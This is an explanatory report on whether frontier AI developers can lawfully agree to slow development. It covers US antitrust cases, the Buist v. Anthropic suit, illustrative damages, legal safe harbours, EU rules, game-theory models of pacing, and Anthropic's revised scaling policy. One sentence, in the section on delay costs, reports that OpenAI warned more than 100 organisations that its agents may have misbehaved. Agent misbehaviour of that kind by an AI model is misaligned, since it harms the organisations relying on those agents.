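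Section 1 applies only when companies act together. A company that slows down on its own does not break it, even if its rivals notice and slow down too. The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers sued the regional companies that had inherited AT&T's local networks, arguing that the companies must have agreed to stay out of one another's territory because none had seriously tried to enter. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because a complaint must give facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour, and each company had its own reasons to stay out. The customers had quoted one chief executive as saying that invading a neighbour's territory might make quick money "but that doesn't make it right". This did not persuade the Court, because in the same interview he had also said that it made no business sense.

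Companies can still make an agreement without signing anything or meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and demanding that they stop cheaper cinemas from undercutting his. Nobody could show that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but the Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the plan needed the others' cooperation and went along with it. If rivals slowed down after an open letter asking them to, their conduct would look uncomfortably similar.

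A public offer can lead to an enforcement case even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a call that Valassis would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The FTC relied on a separate statute that does not require an agreement.

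### Agreements to produce less

Competitors that agree to limit output usually commit a per se offence, because scarcity raises prices just as price-fixing does. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause takes the same form, because rivals promise each other to hold back new models. He quotes the Supreme Court, which condemns such limits "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

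In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered a plan that restricted how many college football games could appear on television. It applied the rule of reason instead of treating the plan as automatically illegal, because sports teams have to agree on some things before there is a game to sell. The colleges' association still lost. AI companies could not easily use this reasoning, since each of them already builds frontier models alone.

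They have a better argument for the rule of reason. Courts are supposed to reserve per se treatment for restraints they know well, and they have no experience of AI pauses. A pace limit also differs from an ordinary cut in output because it doesn't limit the number of subscriptions sold, though it does make subscribers wait longer for a better model.

The Justice Department has sued over an agreement about the pace of innovation before. In January 1969 it sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, including by agreeing to install certain devices only on a common date. They settled that year without a trial, so no court decided which legal test applied. An AI pact would slow down the product itself, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed its safety equipment, but this difference would help an AI company defend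 itself in public more than in court.

Per se offences can also be crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret cartels. A pact that its members announce and explain is an unlikely target, but directors should know that these penalties exist.

### Can safety justify it?

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would produce cheap work that endangered the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".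 Under the Court's reasoning, if competition makes a product dangerous, regulating it is up to Congress.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the potential harm is catastrophic and widespread, and most of the people who would suffer it have bought nothing from the developer. Competition lets customers leave a careless supplier, but it does little to protect a hospital whose systems somebody else's model has broken into. On this view, a court might look more favourably on a monitored pause that begins only after a model has failed a test.

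The distinction is weaker than it looks, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no say in choosing the engineer, and the society had raised this same danger to the public. The remaining difference is the scale of the harm, which makes action more urgent but does not make a judge any better at deciding how much competition to give up for how much safety. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) a unanimous Court again refused to let important social aims excuse a restraint on competition, and said that requests for such exemptions belong with Congress.

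A more promising argument is that safety cooperation helps competition. Customers cannot easily tell which model is safe, so common tests help them compare products and may make them more willing to buy. Courts have long judged industry standards under the rule of reason for similar reasons. The argument easily supports shared tests, audits and incident reports, and it might support a rule that members may not release a model that fails the common test. It does not support a limit on how fast models that pass may improve, which is the part of pacing that Amodei most wants and the hardest to defend.

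### From a voluntary pause to a formal agreement

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most developed proposal for pausing work when a model fails an evaluation. The developer of that model pauses and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Nobody resumes until researchers have investigated the dangerous capability and found ways to contain it.

Felstead compares versions of the scheme and shows that the legal risk depends on what makes the companies stop. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. But each company is then free to carry on, and most would have good commercial reasons to.

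If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the companies make no direct promises to each other. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Courts can treat it as a single conspiracy if each company joined on the understanding that its rivals would too. The cinema manager's letters in *Interstate Circuit* worked in much the same way.

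A formal agreement to pause is the most reliable version but carries the most legal risk, because the companies openly commit to supply less. Courts could treat it as illegal per se.

The terms that would make rivals trust a pact would also help convict its members. In a safety pact, as in a secret cartel, every member gains by cheating while the others comply, so the members need to define cheating, detect it and punish it. A written trigger is therefore evidence of what the companies agreed, and notices that a model has failed are messages between competitors about when to stop. Audits show that each company was relying on the others, and a penalty for leaving early shows that they were committed. A participation threshold is no safer, because it amounts to a written promise to slow down if rivals do. A board can reduce the risk by weakening these terms, but its rivals then have less reason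 to keep the pact.

Looser arrangements also carry risk. Anthropic and OpenAI already share data on how fast their models are improving. Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and this one has an obvious safety purpose. But if both companies later slowed down, a plaintiff would argue that each had used the data to check on the other. An embedded evaluator who works for one company and keeps its secrets does not raise this problem.

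### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit six days later. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing products. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They seek a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction.

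The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the responses that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day as the acceptance. They trace the plan to the July statement by AI company employees, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure" that keeps any one company from slowing down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

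The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Stan reports, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof that they meant to. This is harsh on a company that asks in good faith whether something is lawful, but it shows why a chief executive should consult lawyers before posting.

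The plaintiffs object specifically to rivals agreeing among themselves to do less. According to AP, they do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an antitrust exemption. They also do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger.

The companies have a good answer under *Twombly*. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Hassabis said that the details still needed working through. Nobody named a rate, a trigger or a starting date, so it is hard to say what the companies had agreed to do. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. If one outside estimate is right, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast in November as a year earlier, and its customers got better models sooner. The weeks of private work that Lehane described are more useful to the subscribers because they prove contact between rivals, but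 the press reported that this work concerned a standards body, not a limit on pace.

The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026. Even if the companies win early, later plaintiffs can model their own complaints on this one. A signed pact with a trigger and a start date would give them most of what this complaint lacks.

### What a company could owe

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that four developers sign a pact that delays better models for a year. They have 10 million subscribers between them, who each pay $240 a year, and a jury finds that the subscribers paid 5% too much for what they got:

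- Annual subscriptions: 10 million × $240 = $2.4 billion
- Overcharge: 5% × $2.4 billion = $120 million
- Damages, which the court must triple: 3 × $120 million = $360 million

Any one of the four companies could have to pay the whole $360 million. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays more than its share cannot recover the difference from the others. Courts subtract settlements only after tripling the damages, so if three of the companies settle for $20 million each, the last one still faces $300 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. Each company therefore has a strong reason to settle before the others. A small member of a pact may also be liable for losses suffered mostly by a large member's customers.

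The 5% overcharge is the least reliable figure, because nobody can observe the model that a company would have released without the pact. If the jury put the overcharge at 1%, the total would fall to $72 million. The largest frontier developers could afford either sum. They might be more concerned about the injunction, or about the plaintiffs' right to read years of internal messages about safety.

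### Routes to protection

Encouragement from officials does not protect a company. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that the federal government had known about it and approved. The Court held that only approval under a procedure set by Congress could have protected them. President Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore does not legalise what the companies later agree at their regular meetings, and neither does the call by five state lawmakers for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law, but only through a clear policy that it actively supervises.

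**Petitioning government.** Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), a case about a publicity campaign by railways against truckers. Frontier developers can therefore lobby together for a compulsory limit on the pace of development, but they cannot agree to observe it while they wait. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. Many people thought the fees were too low, and the city did raise them, but the boycott was still illegal per se. The same rule would apply to a joint pause meant to push Congress into acting.

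The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would cut the $360 million above to $120 million. To get that limit, the venture must notify the Justice Department and the FTC. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that joint safety testing could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. The paper suggests that Congress amend the act to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, last for a fixed time and are subject to review.

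Since 2004 the act has also covered bodies that develop standards, provided that they are open and balanced and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify, but those conditions would be difficult to meet with only three members. The act's definition of these bodies also excludes the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not get the same protection for what they did there.

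**A Justice Department letter.** Companies can describe a plan to the department and ask whether it would sue, though this means disclosing the plan to a possible prosecutor. The department can answer quickly when it wants to. In April 2020 it took less than a week to clear a plan by medical distributors to cooperate on protective equipment. A favourable letter only states the department's present intention. It does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a later administration may think differently. In 2015 the department gave the engineering association IEEE a favourable letter about its patent policy, and in 2020 it issued a second letter that withdrew much of the reassurance in the first.

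General guidance would help more companies at once, but little exists. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and Felstead notes that several respondents have asked for room for AI safety work.

**The Defense Production Act** is the strongest existing route. Section 708 lets the President sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and members who follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Companies cannot start the process without a government sponsor, officials must monitor the meetings, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Because the act exists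 mainly to increase production, an administration would also have to explain why national defence required American companies to develop AI more slowly.

**A new law.** If Congress ordered developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A narrower measure, an antitrust exemption for AI companies, has come closer to becoming law. Earlier in 2026 senators had secured one in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but Congress had not enacted any by the time the *Buist* plaintiffs sued. Congress could base an exemption on the one it passed in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. That kind of exemption would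 cover a warning that a model had failed a test better than it would cover a joint decision to stop work.

### Is an exemption needed?

Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks they want barriers that protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the President would set policy on AI, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the government share his suspicion, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

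The suspicion is reasonable, since companies have used safety rules to block competitors before. In the 1980s a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with its own supporters to vote against plastic conduit. The plastic might have been a real fire risk, but a jury found that the company had restrained trade, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. A pace limit would similarly benefit today's leading AI companies by delaying a rival that was about to overtake them.

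Supporters of an exemption answer that fear of being sued stops useful work before a court can rule on it. Schnabel and Crane (2026) back a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though the companies also had trade secrets to protect. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks the fear is excessive. He writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

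In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. One suggested a Justice Department letter but doubted that today's agencies would do the job well. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and because officials could then excuse a cartel for any fashionable social goal. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

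Much of this disagreement comes from treating all safety cooperation alike. Companies do not need an exemption to share test methods, report incidents or hire auditors, although guidance would reassure their lawyers. They probably do need one to promise each other to slow down, and guidance could not fully replace it, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption was sound if he meant the first kind of cooperation. A board should find out which kind its chief executive has in mind.

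### Europe and Australia

EU law is more explicit about pacing. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The treaty also has a clearer exemption than American law. An agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and leaves real competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society at large only if the people who benefit are largely the same as the customers the agreement harms. An AI pact might meet this test because AI has so many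 users. The companies would have to judge for themselves whether their pact was exempt, and would risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they were wrong. In Australia they could first ask the competition regulator to authorise the pact, which it can do if the public benefit outweighs the harm.

### What legal threats did to earlier alliances

Climate alliances in finance suggest how a safety pact might fare if challenged legally. From late 2020, insurers, banks and asset managers formed separate groups whose members promised to cut the emissions linked to their business to net zero by 2050. Members largely set their own targets and could leave at any time, so the commitments were looser than any pause would be.

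The insurers' alliance was the first to break up. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that the antitrust risks were too great. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members demanding information about their cooperation, and AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re were among those that left within weeks. The alliance closed in April 2024, though no court had ruled it illegal.

The six largest American banks left the banking alliance between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025. HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed in the summer of 2025, and the alliance shut down that October. Legal pressure was only part of the reason, because Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and the banks could see that climate pledges would be unpopular in Washington. The insurers' departures are better evidence of the effect of antitrust law, because Munich Re left well before that election and gave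 antitrust law as its reason.

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the three had used their large shareholdings in coal companies to cut coal production and so raise coal prices, and cited the firms' membership of climate groups as evidence of a common plan. BlackRock left the asset managers' climate initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its work days later. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' antitrust theory. In August 2025 the judge in *Texas v. BlackRock* let most of the case go ahead. Vanguard, which had left the initiative in 2022, settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case.

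Vanguard was taken to court even though it had left early, so leaving an AI pact when trouble comes may not protect a company from a lawsuit. The *Texas* ruling is also a reason for caution about *Buist*, because the judge was willing to treat public commitments as part of the evidence of an agreement. However, the states also had other evidence, including how the defendants had voted their shares and a real fall in coal output.

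The Global Alliance for Responsible Media collapsed much faster. Advertisers had set it up in 2019 to agree common definitions of harmful content, so they could avoid advertising beside it. On 6 August 2024 Musk's social network X sued the trade association behind it and several large advertisers, accusing them of organising a boycott. Two days later the association told members that it was closing the alliance, which had a tiny staff and could not afford to defend the case. In March 2026, about a year and a half after the alliance closed, a federal judge in Dallas dismissed X's suit because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers.

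Frontier developers can afford better lawyers than that alliance could, and some of their leaders believe that the danger threatens everyone, including themselves. But a pact among four or five companies has far fewer members to lose than the banks' alliance, which still had more than a hundred after the big American banks left. If one leading AI company withdrew because of a lawsuit, the pact might fall below its participation threshold, which would release all the others.

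## When does slowing down cost a company its place in the market?

How far a company falls behind by slowing down depends mostly on whether its rivals slow down too, and partly on what it delays. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead by about half if the nearest rival did not slow down.

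### What a delay costs

Most obviously, a company that slows down releases its models later and loses some customers. Many businesses can switch fairly easily from one developer's model to another's, so a company whose model is second best for six weeks may lose orders. But not every customer needs the strongest model, and Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race to build it is the best sales pitch.

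A delay can also cost a company investment and staff. A developer pays for its data centres whether or not it is training models in them, although it can use the spare chips to serve customers. Shareholders who expected rapid growth may sell, and researchers who want to work on the best models may move to the company that has them. Anthropic's shareholders did not seem alarmed on the day of the announcement, when its shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had dipped below its offer price the week before.

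The hardest loss to see comes from AI that speeds up AI research. Developers use their best model to help build the next one, so a company that falls behind also works with a weaker model and can fall further behind. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a 14-day wait to delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both sets of estimates use the forecasting model of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project,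 so they are not independent.

Lifland also estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay with the models the company already has, so Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales but very little research. The 14-day wait, by contrast, restricts only research on future models, so Anthropic could still sell the new one while it waits. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the 14-day commitment in full and calls it hopelessly inadequate.

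Companies that move fast have delays too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved. If a steadier pace prevented just one of these setbacks, a company might lose no time by slowing down. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a steadier pace would have prevented them, and Anthropic has had incidents too.

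### Leaders and followers

A pact that holds every company to the same rate of progress protects whoever is ahead. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and gains a month every quarter. It would catch up in a year without a pact, but under one it would still be four months behind when the pact ended, and the leader would have had the best model on the market throughout. A follower therefore has good reason to ask for something in return for joining, such as the leader's safety methods or an early end date.

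A pause triggered by an evaluation can have the opposite effect. The leader's model will usually be the first to show a dangerous capability, so the leader stops first. If the leader is four months ahead and pauses for three, a follower that keeps working ends up one month behind. Alaga and Schuett's scheme reduces this effect by having the other developers also stop similar work. To tell whether a pact favours leaders or followers, directors need to know whether it limits speed or capability, and who has to stop.

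A leading company may also fear losing influence if it slows down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a responsible company leads its rivals to follow its example. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best for the company in front. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a company can also do it from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Losing influence is therefore a weaker reason to keep racing than losing customers.

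### A two-company example

The numbers in this example are invented, and they leave out harm to anyone except the two companies. Each company either paces or races. If both pace, each will be worth 48 (in billions of dollars, say), with a 2% chance that an AI disaster ruins them both. If either of them races, the chance of ruin becomes r for both. Their expected values are then:

- Both pace: 48 × 0.98 = 47.04 each
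- Both race: 50 × (1 − r) each
- Only one races: 70 × (1 − r) for the racer and 25 × (1 − r) for the company left behind

| Chance of ruin if anyone races (r) | Both pace | Both race | Lone racer | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47.04 | 48.50 | 67.90 | 24.25 |
| 20% | 47.04 | 40.00 | 56.00 | 20.00 |
| 40% | 47.04 | 30.00 | 42.00 | 15.00 |

Below about 6%, racing earns both companies more than pacing does, so a pact has no commercial benefit for them. Everyone else might still want one, because at 3%, racing makes a disaster 1.5 times as likely as it would be if both companies paced.

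From about 6% to 33%, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both paced. At 20%, a company whose rival paces gets 56 by racing and 47.04 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 40 by racing and 20 by pacing. So both race and get 40 each, less than the 47.04 each would get if both paced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace does not help by itself, because each company would gain by breaking it.

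When the risk from racing is above about 33%, a company does best to pace if its rival does. At 40%, the payoff is then 47.04 for pacing and 42 for racing. But if the rival races, the company still does best to race too, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival to pace. It needs less trust as racing becomes more dangerous. At 40%, it should pace only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that its rival will too. At 60%, a chance of about 34% is enough.

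### Can rivals hold back without a contract?

Real companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, rather than choosing once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to.

In the model, each company picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. The risk stays the same or grows as it moves further past. Until a disaster happens, each unit of a company's own progress raises its profit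 at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither company could do better by changing only its own. In the racing equilibrium, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races to catch up. The leader may run past the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at the same rate as safety.

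Which equilibrium is possible depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express this as a single rate of disaster and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get if both race rather than both slow down. If the danger is below this cutoff, neither has a reason to hold back. The upper cutoff is the growth one company gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

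Suppose a year of racing raises a company's profit by about 20%, a year of its rival's racing lowers it by about 10%, and safety advances half as fast as racing. If the danger is the same at any distance past the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 5% a year and 0.5 × 0.20 = 10% a year. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Faster safety research therefore makes companies more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by waiting for it.

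When risk is high, the two-company example gives a bleaker result than Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example, racing remains the best reply to a racing rival however large r is, because neither company can make the world safer by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down alone can reduce the danger for a time, because the danger comes from the most capable system and the leader owns it. A follower that slows down alone reduces no danger in either version.

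Between the cutoffs, a leader that slows down runs the risk that its rival will carry on. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a company with a small lead waits for its rival to draw level and then has to resume racing. It ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the outset. The loss is only 1.5%, so testing a rival's intentions may sometimes cost little. The model also implies that companies already far enough past the safety threshold will race on even though the danger is high, because waiting for safety to catch up costs them too much.

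The model assumes two companies with the same top speed, no new entrants and no way for AI to accelerate research. It also assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate, which companies cannot raise by spending more. Companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to others, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted that harm. Nobody has measured α, β or the rate of disaster for a real AI company. The model is useful to a board mainly because it identifies what to estimate, and because the pacing it describes needs no agreement and so would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

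### Agreements that members have reason to keep

With more than two companies, some may prefer to let the others slow down. The economist Scott Barrett studies which environmental treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Treaties need this property because no world government enforces them, and an AI pact needs it because a court will not enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law.

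A simplified version of Barrett's reasoning, again with invented numbers, shows the difficulty. Suppose each of five developers loses 10 by pacing, but each one that paces makes all five better off by 3 because a disaster becomes less likely. A company that paces alone loses 7. If all five pace, each gains 5 × 3 − 10 = 5. But a company that drops out while the other four continue gains 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 5, so the pact of five would not last. A pact of four can last. Each member gains 2 but would lose that gain by leaving, because the remaining three would each lose 1 by continuing and so would stop too.

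With a participation threshold of five, nobody slows down unless all five companies join. A company that refuses gains nothing, so it does better to join and gain 5. The threshold also protects whoever signs first. However, four companies would still gain 2 each by going ahead without the fifth, so the fifth may refuse and wait for them to give in. The threshold works only if companies believe that the members will stick to it.

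The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used such a threshold. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so they could not enjoy the benefits while taking over the members' business. AI companies would struggle to copy the trade restrictions, because a joint refusal to deal with outsiders is a serious antitrust risk.

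Barrett also found that people cooperate better when they know exactly where the danger lies. In experiments he ran with Astrid Dannenberg, groups could avoid a shared loss by contributing enough money in total. Most groups succeeded when they knew the amount required, but nearly all failed when they knew only a range, because each player hoped a smaller total would be enough. AI companies face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows which capability would cause a disaster. A pact with a specific test result as its trigger at least gives them a definite limit, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

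### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, said that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on rivals pausing too, and Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

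Under the new policy, whether Anthropic delays a model that could dramatically speed up AI research depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. But the policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay if competitors are close behind and even one of them is careless. This is the most likely situation, because American developers are only a few months apart.

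Critics called the change a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the comments, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another objection was that if a company can change a commitment whenever it likes, it has not committed itself to anything. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had always expected voluntary policies to work by leading to regulation.

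Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They worry that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks under the new policy, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

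A company that stops alone does risk losing ground to its rivals, but this was just as foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. A board that is unwilling to stop while its rivals continue should say so in its promise from the start. Anthropic's later six-week delay suggests that a company may still be willing to accept a modest disadvantage alone, at a time it chooses.

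### Rivals in China

Chinese developers would be outside any pact among American companies, so Amodei argues that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that a longer slowdown would create a "significant national security risk". Amodei also hopes that slowing down could give alignment researchers "even an extra year or two", but Parrack estimates that the American lead in AI research is only a few months. If Parrack is right, a one-year slowdown would break Amodei's rule unless China slowed down too or the United States had some other advantage.

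Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that any slowdown is too much, and Sacks spent the day of Amodei's September essay promoting similar arguments. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. Customers who tire of waiting for an American model delayed by a slowdown could switch to them.

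Critics who worry more about safety object that the American lead is far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research needs, and less about China's intentions.

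In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei would need to explain which capabilities matter, how large a lead would be dangerous, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.

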